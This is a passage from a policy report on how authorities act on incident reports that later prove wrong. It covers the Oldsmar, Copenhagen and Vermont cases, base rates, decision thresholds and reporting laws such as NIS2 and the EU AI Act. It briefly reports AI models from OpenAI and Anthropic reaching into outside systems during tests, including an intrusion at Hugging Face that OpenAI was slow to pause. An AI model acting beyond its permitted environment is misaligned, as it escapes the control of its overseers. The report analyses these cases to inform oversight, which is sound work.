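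Twenty-four House Democrats, led by Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, wrote to the FAA on 24 November. They asked for proof that it had validated SMART before expanding it nationwide, and asked how air traffic control would keep running if the software failed. Their letter, which mentioned the ground stop, was the closest thing to a policy demand based on the suspicion.

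The campaign against SMART began before the outage. Beyer had sought its suspension in September, and *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported a call for a pause on 13 October. Larsen and his colleagues had requested an audit that month. The ground stop gave them another occasion to press their case, and their new requests were no stronger than the earlier ones. The new requests would be reasonable even if SMART had nothing to do with the outage, since any tool that covers the whole country needs a plan for when it breaks down.

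The other responses concerned the network. The FAA froze router installations, a Senate panel scheduled a hearing on "Preventing the Next Ground Stop", and Duffy called for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, for which Congress had already provided $12.5 billion. The outage only partly supports Duffy's request. Old equipment helps explain why the flood of data spread so far, but the flood began while a contractor was installing the replacement.

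## What the corrections changed and what they left in place

The nationwide ground stop of November 2026 ended the same evening, so the FAA had nothing to withdraw when it settled on a router in Arkansas as the cause. Advisories, equipment purchases and rules last longer, and a convincing correction does not by itself make anyone revise them.

### The cases compared

Lags run from the first public claim. A dash means that no known government measure relied on the first report.

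| Case | First claimant | Evidence at the time | Measure taken | Correction lag | Who corrected | Kind of correction | Measure reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois pump, 2011 | State fusion centre | Foreign login in a log | Alerts to officials and Congress | 5 days | ICS-CERT and FBI | Reattribution | Senate inquiry criticised the alerts |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | County sheriff | Operator saw cursor and setting move | Federal advisory, later cited for grants and rules | 26 months | FBI | Unproven closure | Advisory partly reworded |
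| Spring crash, 2021 | Local constable | Positions of the bodies | — | 23 days for first contrary evidence, 6 months for the driver | NTSB | Reattribution | — |
| Air Force drone, 2023 | Colonel Hamilton | His own anecdote | — | 7 days from publication | Hamilton | Retraction | — |
| Cruise, 2023 | Cruise | Incomplete video | Permits suspended, after the correction | 3 weeks | California DMV | Omission exposed | No review known |
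| "80% of ransomware", 2025 | MIT and Safe Security researchers | Labels on eight gangs | — | Nearly 7 months | MIT, after outside criticism | Limited retraction | — |
| PromptLock, 2025 | ESET | Program samples | — | 8 days | ESET, after contact with NYU | Makers identified | — |
| Copenhagen, 2025 | Airport employee | Eyewitness sighting | Closure, drone ban, new equipment | 9 months | Copenhagen Police | Unproven closure | Military response only |
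| El Paso, 2026 | Transportation secretary | None published | Overnight closure | No official correction | Anonymous officials, same day | Disputed, never withdrawn | Lawmakers asked for an inquiry |
| AI models in outside systems, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their own logs | Tighter security at OpenAI, kill-switch bill proposed | 5 to 6 weeks | The same companies | Partial reattribution | Companies added changes to training |
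| AI theory of the outages, 2026 | Unnamed industry source | Several failures in one week | Ground stop, ordered before the theory | None, since officials had already blamed a router | FAA | Theory never adopted | Senate hearing scheduled |

The corrections in the Illinois, PromptLock and Air Force drone cases came within about a week, before any government had bought equipment or written a rule. The Copenhagen and Oldsmar corrections took nine and 26 months, and by then officials had spent money or published guidance. Quick corrections may keep officials from acting, or officials who have already acted may slow a correction because they have a decision to defend. Two slow cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the correction of the MIT paper was also slow even though no government is known to have relied on it.

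Companies, universities and individuals were more willing than public bodies to revise their claims. The FBI and the Copenhagen police both ended up claiming less than they had at first, but neither said it had been wrong.

No authority withdrew a lasting measure because the report behind it proved unreliable. CISA came closest when it partly reworded the Oldsmar advisory. Both airport closures ended within hours, long before any investigation did, and Denmark's ban on civilian drones covered only the week of a summit. San Francisco was the only case in which the corrected account led to the measure.

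These cases are known because somebody corrected or publicly disputed them, so they cannot show how often incident reports are wrong. If authorities receive *N* reports, a share *e* of them is wrong and somebody corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

corrected cases = N × e × c

Ten corrected cases among 1,000 reports could mean that 1% of the reports were wrong and every error was found, or equally that half were wrong and only 2% of the errors were found. The average correction lag also looks shorter than it should, because errors that nobody has found yet have no lag to record.

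Claims that an alarm was false can be mistaken too. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental scares that critics had cited as cases of needless regulation. Four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that a government had imposed a measure and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. Most of the rest had never led to regulation, involved another risk that critics had left out, or were trade-offs between two risks.

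By that standard, none of the cases in the table is a proven regulatory false alarm. Oldsmar and Copenhagen would count as unsettled, and the Air Force drone case led to no regulation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count supports only the narrower claim that critics had found few provable examples. Their strict definition excludes all unsettled cases, which may still be false alarms.

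### Reasoning from a withdrawn claim

People often keep reasoning from information they know has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The classic experiment is by Johnson and Seifert (1994). Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek describe and repeat it in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (2023).

American psychology students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire, which might have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the closet, and later that the closet had in fact been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, yet the first group more often brought up the paint and gas when explaining the fire. The usual measure of such a difference is

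d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups and s is the standard deviation of scores within them. Johnson and Seifert's result was d = 1.52, which is very large.

Laurent and colleagues ran the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas. People who had read the withdrawn claim gave those answers an average of 21.7 points out of 60. The control group gave them 15.8, close to the 15 an even split would produce. The effect, d = 0.69, was less than half the original, and with so few participants its true size could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

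Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, agree that misinformation keeps some influence after a correction but disagree about how much. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small average effect of r = −0.05, or a d of about 0.1. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which covered 6,878 people, put the effect between d = 0.75 and d = 1.06. This gap makes any single figure for the strength of the effect unreliable. It probably arises because the two teams included different studies and made different comparisons.

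Researchers also disagree about whether corrections change beliefs about science. Chan and Albarracín pooled 75 studies and found no clear effect on average (d = 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) rejected that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

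Researchers agree more on what helps. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's view of the world and come from the source of the original claim. They work less well when that source was credible, when people had already heard the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction. A warning in advance helps a little. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), found that telling people beforehand that misinformation can keep influencing them after a correction reduced that influence. A general reminder that the media don't always check facts did less.

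Corrections also work better when they offer another explanation than when they only say the claim was wrong, according to evidence cited in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. One theory is that readers build a mental account of an event and are reluctant to remove its cause if nothing replaces it. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested this theory with 435 people, who read an invented news report about the shutdown of a waterworks. The first claim and its retraction came from either journalists or bloggers. The retracted claim kept more influence when its source was credible and less when the retraction's source was credible, mostly because credibility changed how readers understood the event. Credibility made no difference when readers learned who the sources were only after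 reading what they had said.

The Oldsmar correction met almost none of the favourable conditions. It came two years late, after senior officials had repeated the claim, and the FBI offered no other explanation. When a case is closed as unproven, investigators can rarely offer one because they don't know what happened, so the first account remains the only complete one. By contrast, the NTSB could say who had been driving the Tesla in Spring and how he probably came to be in the back seat. In Illinois, DHS first announced only that there had been no intrusion. The explanation, a contractor's holiday in Russia, became public eight days later.

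Corrections may repair a person's reputation more easily than they dislodge a false explanation. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which participants read one damaging claim about a person and then its retraction. The claim had a small lasting effect in one experiment and none in the other two. That is mildly encouraging for people such as the couple whom police wrongly arrested over the Gatwick drones, though an arrest in the national news is much more memorable than a sentence in an experiment.

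Most of this research concerns individuals reading invented stories. Much of what survived the Oldsmar correction was on old web pages that nobody had edited, so its survival doesn't need a psychological explanation.

### Do false alarms wear out trust?

Officials worry that people who have lived through a false alarm will ignore the next warning. Tornado warnings in the United States are a good place to test this, because about three in four are false alarms and the National Weather Service keeps count. Its measure is

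false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits)

where a hit is a warning that a tornado does follow.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in places with a higher false-alarm ratio, after controlling for other factors such as tornado strength. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had responded less to warnings, but did not observe what people did when warned.

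In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of the event what they had done. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether residents took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This counts against the idea that false alarms affect behavior by eroding trust, since people can hardly lose trust because of a record they haven't noticed. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

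Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states and found no link between the actual false alarm ratio and protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, the average ratio in their counties was about 87%, and for about 30% of residents every recent warning had been false. With so little variation, a real effect would be hard to detect. Lim and colleagues also cite a study by Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the Weather Service, so issuing fewer warnings could also lower trust if more tornadoes were missed.

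The studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, though probably less than officials fear. The damage may be worse where the same device fails repeatedly in one small place. In the town of Carnation, Washington, where an evacuation siren kept sounding by mistake, a resident told Nautilus, "I just don't trust it anymore," and said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

People in the path of a storm soon find out whether a tornado warning was right, but readers of an incident report may never learn that it was wrong. A plant manager who read the Oldsmar advisory in 2021 might never have learned that the FBI could not confirm the attack, and people don't lose trust over an error they haven't heard about. An agency that corrects itself quietly may therefore keep its readers' trust for a while, but it leaves them misinformed.

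### Sound measures from unsound reports

A false report can still lead to a useful measure. It may expose a real weakness, and it can make officials pay attention when years of routine audits have not. Security at Oldsmar and in Illinois was weak whether or not anyone had broken in, and the Danish military's new training and combined sensors would be useful even if every sighting had been an aeroplane.

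Officials can also make the right decision and have it look wrong later. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new influenza strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million, but the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner count this among their four real false alarms, but argue that the decision was not obviously an overreaction given what scientists knew at the time. The decision also left the United States with a national disease surveillance system and a better understanding of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder.

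The same case also shows the limits of the argument, because a useful by-product does not justify a measure if the government could have obtained it separately with less harm and fewer resources. Researchers studied the syndrome because it had appeared among people who received the vaccine, and by mid-December 1976 the authorities knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The programme also drew resources away from other health risks. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have kept much of the preparedness and avoided most of the harm. The head of the disease control agency thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

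Critics of acting on weak reports also reply that money and attention are limited, so a measure aimed at the wrong cause takes the place of a better one. Oldsmar is good evidence for this, because the federal advisory left out the obvious software protection against a typing error. The 80% figure could have misdirected company budgets in the same way, and the proposed AI kill switch was a poor match for OpenAI's slow response to its own warnings. The Texas case avoided this problem, because no known rule was based on the claim that the driver's seat was empty.

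The Danish case supports both sides of the argument. Mobile equipment for use among civilians may well be worth having, but the military paid for it with money meant for wartime defence. If most of the sightings were mistaken, Denmark moved that money away from a threat already visible in Ukraine to address one that may not have existed.

The two arguments conflict less when a measure works regardless of the cause, such as the small dosing pump in the Oldsmar advisory. Such advice still holds after a correction, but advice that assumes there was an attacker needs to be reviewed.

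### Why measures outlast corrections

Officials have often committed the money by the time a correction arrives. Denmark announced its counter-drone funding more than eight months before the Copenhagen police closed their case. Cities in Florida had their security budgets approved soon after the Oldsmar press conferences, two years before the FBI's doubts became public. A signed purchase contract is hard to reverse, and cancelling it may cost nearly as much as going ahead.

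The person correcting a claim also tends to be less prominent than the person who made it. Denmark's prime minister spoke of an attack, and a chief police inspector later announced that nobody could confirm it. The sheriff in Florida held a press conference, while the FBI gave reporters a single sentence. Hey and colleagues' findings on credibility suggest that this difference matters, although the police and the FBI are established sources. The larger problem is probably that fewer people hear the correction.

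Often nobody is responsible for reopening the decision. The FBI investigated Oldsmar, but CISA published the advisory and Congress voted on the grants. In Denmark, neither the police nor the military had to assess whether closing the airport had been proportionate. An official who reopens such a question takes a personal risk, because the public will remember who relaxed the precautions if a real attack follows, while few people notice unnecessary precautions.

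Measures with a built-in end or renewal date are more likely to be reconsidered. NHTSA reconsidered its crash-reporting order in 2026 because the approval was due for renewal, not because of a correction. The swine flu programme had a natural test in the winter of 1976–77, when the disease did not return, but food irradiation had no such test. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after studies found harm in animals. It began to allow new uses in 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe, but many shoppers still avoided it. Hansen and Tickner recommend that governments plan for re-evaluation when they first make a decision.

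Some measures stay in place after a correction for good reasons. The war in Ukraine and the 2026 attacks on Minnesota's water systems justify caution better than the sightings over Copenhagen or the moving cursor at Oldsmar did, though a new reason for caution can call for different measures.

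## How much evidence should come before an alert or emergency measure

Governments seldom withdraw a measure after the report behind it is discredited, so the strength of the evidence matters a great deal when they first act. The evidence required should depend on how easily the measure can be reversed. A utility needs less evidence to disconnect a suspicious laptop, which it can reconnect the next day, than a navy needs to board another country's ship, which cannot be undone.

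### One laptop in Vermont

On 29 December 2016 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report on "Grizzly Steppe", their name for hacking by Russia's intelligence services. It came with a list of technical traces that network staff could search for, including 876 internet addresses.

Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont, searched its computers, found a match on one laptop, isolated it and told federal officials. On the evening of 30 December, The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through a Vermont utility. The utility replied that the laptop was not connected to its grid systems. The Post rewrote the article and added an editor's note that withdrew the claim about the grid but still described the laptop as hacked.

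On 2 January 2017 the Post reported that Russian government hackers did not appear to have targeted the utility. An employee had been checking a Yahoo email account when the laptop connected to an address on the federal list. Investigators found a package of criminal hacking tools on the laptop, but it seemed unrelated to Grizzly Steppe. The correction took a few hours for the claim about the grid and three days for the claim about Russia.

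Vermont's politicians reacted before the second correction. Governor Peter Shumlin called Vladimir Putin "one of the world's leading thugs" and accused him of trying to hack the grid. Senator Patrick Leahy warned of attempts to shut it down "in the middle of winter", and Congressman Peter Welch called Russian hacking "systemic, relentless, predatory". Their fear had some basis, since hackers had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine a year earlier. No known government measure relied on the story. President Barack Obama had expelled 35 Russian officials over election interference the day before the story appeared, so it cannot have prompted the expulsions.

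The match was weak evidence because innocent traffic could produce it too. An internet address identifies a machine, and hackers often work through machines that many other people use. Micah Lee reported in The Intercept in January 2017 that at least 367 of the 876 addresses were Tor exit points, or had been in the previous few years. Tor is a network that hides its users' identities by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. The federal report had warned that some traffic from the listed addresses might be legitimate.

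Publishing the list was still reasonable, since searching a log takes little effort and may reveal a real intruder. Officials and reporters later made the mistake of treating a match as proof of an intrusion, when it was only a reason to examine the laptop.

### From a match to a probability

Suppose that utilities send in 1,000 alerts and that 10 of them concern a real intruder. The base rate is then 1%. Investigators apply a test that catches 90% of the real threats and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 9 of the 10 real threats and about 50 of the other 990, so the share of flagged alerts that are real is

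9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

The figure is much lower than many people expect from a test that catches 90% of threats, because harmless alerts outnumber real ones 99 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many errors.

The test is still useful, because it raises the probability from 1% to 15%. Working in odds makes its contribution easier to see:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (0.90 / 0.05)

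The odds of a real threat start at 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 18 gives 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is the same 15%. A second, independent test of equal quality multiplies the odds by 18 again, giving 36 to 11, or about 77%. About eight real threats and two or three false alarms pass both tests.

A match with a widely used address is a far worse test than this one. If half of all harmless alerts also involved the address, matching on it would flag 495 harmless alerts along with the 9 real threats, so fewer than 2% of the flagged alerts would be real.

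The jump to 77% depends on the second test being independent. That means a harmless alert that fooled the first test is no more likely than any other harmless alert to fool the second. In practice, the second signal often repeats the first. Suppose that it copies the first result some of the time and is otherwise independent:

| How often the second signal copies the first | Share of twice-flagged alerts that are real |
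|---|---|
| Never | 77% |
| 10% of the time | 53% |
| Half the time | 25% |
| Always | 15% |

An independent second test removes nearly all the false alarms, leaving two or three. If the second test copies the first result even 10% of the time, almost five more get through, and they make up a large part of the alarms that remain.

Two utilities that find the same shared address in their logs provide little more evidence than one. Burlington Electric's general manager, Neale Lunderville, said that federal officials had seen the same kind of traffic elsewhere in the country. This was a sign that the indicator picked up ordinary traffic, though it might have sounded like evidence of a wider attack. Reports are even less independent in confirmation loops like the one in Copenhagen, where a witness mistook the police helicopter for a drone.

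The weak point of this calculation is the base rate, which authorities often don't know. For the European drone reports of 2025, the share involving a Russian drone could have been anywhere from 7% to 76%. An agency can still run the calculation with a low and a high guess and see whether its decision would change.

### Weighing the cost against the loss

A probability alone does not settle whether to act. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* should the threat be real, its expected benefit is the probability of the threat, *p*, multiplied by *L*. The measure is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

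p > C / L

The figures for the two measures below are invented. Isolating a laptop takes some staff time and interrupts a day's work, but staff can reverse it. Replacing control equipment across a region is expensive, and its effects last for decades.

| | Isolate one laptop | Replace a region's control equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,000 | $40 million |
| Loss prevented if the threat is real | $500,000 | $80 million |
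| Probability needed | 0.4% | 50% |
| Alert only (1%) | Act | Wait |
| One test (15%) | Act | Wait |
| Two tests, second copies half the time (25%) | Act | Wait |
| Two independent tests (77%) | Act | Act |

On these figures, a utility should isolate the laptop before running any tests, even though 99 in 100 such alerts are false. The same reasoning applies to American tornado warnings. Most are false alarms, but they can still be worth issuing because sheltering for half an hour is only a small inconvenience.

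The rule does not account for the fact that an authority can often wait for more evidence before deciding. In the example, buying the equipment after one test would lose about $28 million on average. Waiting for the second, independent test and buying only if it was positive would gain about $4 million on average, provided that no attack came in the meantime and the test cost little. An authority that can reverse a measure has a similar advantage, because it can act at once and stop when better evidence arrives, losing only what it has spent by then.

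The rule also assumes that the measure would work against the actual cause, so the probability to use is that of the specific threat the measure addresses. This is often lower than the probability that something happened. At the Oldsmar waterworks in Florida, the lye setting certainly changed. If officials had thought there was a 40% chance that a hacker had changed it, they should have used 40% when deciding on defences against hackers. A limit on the values the control screen would accept protects against both hackers and typing errors, so the probability for that measure would have been close to 100%.

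Finally, the rule adds up costs and losses as if one person bore them all. Airlines and passengers bear the cost of closing an airport, but the official who keeps it open takes the blame if an aircraft hits a drone, so the official has a reason to act on weaker evidence than the rule requires. A company deciding whether to halt a profitable product has the opposite incentive. The rule also treats a certain loss of $1 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $100 million, although a small town might survive losing $1 million but not $100 million. It also leaves out any effect a false alarm has on trust in the next warning.

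### Stating probability and confidence separately

Officials who have estimated a probability still have to convey it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

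American intelligence agencies now have a standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that assigns probability ranges to such words. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "likely" 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. In the example above, an analyst would therefore call an intruder "very unlikely" after one positive test and "likely" after two independent ones.

Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, separately from the probability of the event. The rating reflects the basis for the judgement, including how good the sources are and how much the analysts had to assume. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Agencies can agree on a judgement with different levels of confidence. In January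 2017, a week after the Vermont story, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

The decision rule compares only the probability with *C / L*. Confidence in that probability affects whether to wait. When confidence is low, the next piece of evidence could change the estimate a lot, so a short delay or a measure with an early expiry date is worth more.

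An alert about the Burlington laptop, written in this way, might have read:

> A laptop at one electricity utility connected to an internet address on the federal list. The laptop is not connected to the grid's controls. Russian government hackers are very unlikely (5–20%) to have been responsible. Confidence in this judgement is low, because legitimate users also use such addresses and nobody has yet examined the laptop. Utilities that find the same match should isolate the computer and report it. An update will follow by noon on Tuesday.

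The range here is illustrative, but the order matters. The observation comes first, then the attribution with its probability, then the reason for doubt. The federal advisory on Oldsmar expressed caution about the intruder's method when it should have expressed caution about whether there was an intruder. Promising an update also commits someone to revisiting the question, which nobody at Oldsmar seems to have been required to do.

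Careful wording has limits. The Post's story came from officials speaking anonymously, and no drafting standard would have applied to them. Some readers will also ignore a warning if the threat is described as very unlikely, even when the recommended step is easy. Explaining in the alert why the step is still worth taking can reduce that problem.

### A chatbot's finding about a Chinese ship

The American military reportedly came close to a much more dangerous mistake in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated across the military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

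According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

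CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, one of whom called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". According to Schuler, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not immediately responded either. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

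The story is therefore itself an incident report that no official body has publicly confirmed. Four sources who agree are better evidence than one, but they may all have learned of the episode from the same internal account, which would make them weaker evidence than four independent sources. The core of the account is that the chatbot's finding was wrong and the military stopped the operation. The claim that there was a risk of war is one person's judgement. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a serious diplomatic incident as the expected result of a boarding and a wider conflict as possible only in the wrong circumstances, which seems a safer reading.

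If CNN's account is right, the error spread partly because the report looked like any other. Commanders can normally take a familiar format as a sign that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. Here the second use of AI added the format but no new evidence, so the finished report deserved no more trust than the chatbot's first answer. Readers could also mistake the mixture of public and classified material for agreement between two independent sources, when a single program had drawn the conclusion from both.

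AI also lowers the base rate. An analyst who reads manifests by hand will probably check only ships that already look suspicious. A chatbot makes it easy to check many more, most of them harmless. If an agency screens 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 and there are still 10 real threats, the test described earlier flags the same 9 real ones and about 500 false ones. The share of flagged cases that are real falls from 15% to below 2%, even though the test is just as accurate. The Chinese ship was apparently already under suspicion, so this may not explain that error, but it will matter as agencies automate more of their screening.

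Requiring each report to show which conclusions came from an AI system and which original records a person has checked would address both problems. In this case, rereading the manifest intelligence was enough to expose the mistake, but it is less clear that the military can count on such a check. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that there were no standard joint guidelines for catching them. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, noted that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, so it is unclear whose software needs attention. Feng's article, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts and no government official.

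Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, gave the clearest political response. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that they asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter cited the ship and a separate report that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators wrote of "potential AI-hallucination" and "potential mistakes", and asked investigators to find out whether there had been other serious failures unknown to the public.

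Their request for an investigation cites the incident and is proportionate to the evidence. An investigation is a small burden compared with a military error of this kind, and it would be worthwhile even if CNN's sources had exaggerated. A ban on chatbots in intelligence work would need stronger evidence, because analysts would also lose whatever help chatbots give them in finding real threats.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, according to Congress's auditors, the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, shortly before the ship incident. No published source links the vacancies to the analyst's mistake.

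### When the harm would be fast and irreversible

The argument for a low alert threshold is strongest when waiting for proof could mean acting too late. If a heavy drone is near a runway, the first proof may be a collision, which could do far more harm than holding aircraft for a few minutes. On that reasoning, the Danish authorities were right to stop flights for the first minutes after one worker's report, even though police had still not confirmed a drone nine months later. The later hours of the closure need a separate justification, because the disruption kept growing and the evidence did not obviously improve.

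OpenAI's slow response to its own warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion also supports acting early. Pausing a test does little harm and is easy to reverse, so even a modest chance that the models would reach outside systems would have justified a pause. The company later adopted a rule to pause tests unless staff can quickly show that a severe alert is false, which sets a very low threshold of evidence for a reversible measure.

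Critics of low thresholds can point out that a large enough potential loss justifies almost any measure. If officials value a catastrophe at $1 trillion, under the rule they should spend $1 billion on any threat with a probability above one in a thousand. Nobody can reliably tell from a single odd log entry whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, yet the decision depends on that difference. Low thresholds also invite manipulation. A hostile state that knows one sighting will close an airport can cause expensive disruption with a cheap drone or just a false report.

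A harder objection to acting on weak evidence is that the emergency measure may be irreversible too. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and knew that the system was new. Its satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. A real attack would have been about as fast and irreversible as any harm can be, but so would retaliation, and a low threshold for it would have been disastrous.

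Petrov reasoned from base rates, asking how likely such a small attack was before he trusted the sensor. It helped that his job was to report, not to launch. A low threshold for waking a superior can coexist with a very high one for firing a missile.

The same separation applies to the reported response to the Chinese ship. Sending up aircraft on weak evidence was defensible because the military could recall them. Boarding needed much better evidence because the United States could not have undone an armed raid on a Chinese vessel. Officials probably also had more time than their preparations suggest. A cargo ship travels at roughly the speed of a bicycle, so unless it was close to port, they could have spent several hours checking the manifest before losing the chance to intercept it. At Oldsmar, any poisoned water would have taken at least 24 hours to reach the taps. Officials who believe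 they must act at once can test that belief by working out when the harm would arrive, which is often easier to establish than who or what is causing it.

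## How reporting laws treat a first report that may be wrong

A company that suspects a serious failure may be legally required to report it weeks before anyone knows the cause, so some reports will name the wrong one. Lawmakers can prepare for this by asking for the bare facts first and the cause later, and by requiring somebody to reopen the question if the reported cause proves wrong. Aviation rules do both. The new AI laws do some of this to separate the facts from the cause, but very little to require that wrong conclusions be reopened.

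### Aviation and cyber security

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets out the rules for investigating air accidents. If an accident involves an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg, investigators must normally send a preliminary report to the other countries concerned within 30 days. The report gives data from the early stages of the investigation and need not name a cause. The investigating country decides whether to publish it.

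The final report sets out the facts, analysis, causes and any safety recommendations. The country must publish it within 12 months if possible, and otherwise publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. It must reopen a closed case if significant new evidence appears. Under Annex 13, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it must be kept separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability.

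Staged reporting does not stop people from treating a preliminary report as a verdict. An Air India airliner crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people, and Indian investigators published their preliminary report a month later. According to the report, both engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff" just after take-off, and one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel. The other pilot denied doing so. The investigators named no cause, but within days news stories were suggesting that the captain was responsible. The head of the American NTSB called such coverage premature and speculative.

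Cyber security law works on a shorter timetable. In its second network security directive, NIS2, the European Union (2022) set reporting duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health. They must report a "significant" incident, one that has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The reports go to the national cyber incident team or another competent authority:

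| Report | Deadline | Required contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected |
| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any technical traces of an intruder |
| Intermediate report | When the authority asks | Current status |
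| Final report | One month after the notification | Detailed description, likely root cause, countermeasures and effects across borders |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation files a progress report and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

Under Article 23 of NIS2, the early warning has to mention only a suspicion of foul play, and even the final report needs only the "likely" cause. That standard is realistic, but the timetable ends with the final report, and the article has no counterpart to aviation's rule on reopening a case. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state writes its own version and could add such a rule.

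### The AI laws in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores credit or sorts emergency calls, to report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

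According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspecting a link is enough to trigger the duty, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, but there is no deadline for the complete one.

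The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 and opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it, or probably would not have. This includes indirect harm, such as a doctor making a wrong diagnosis because an AI system misread a scan. A provider that cannot tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway.

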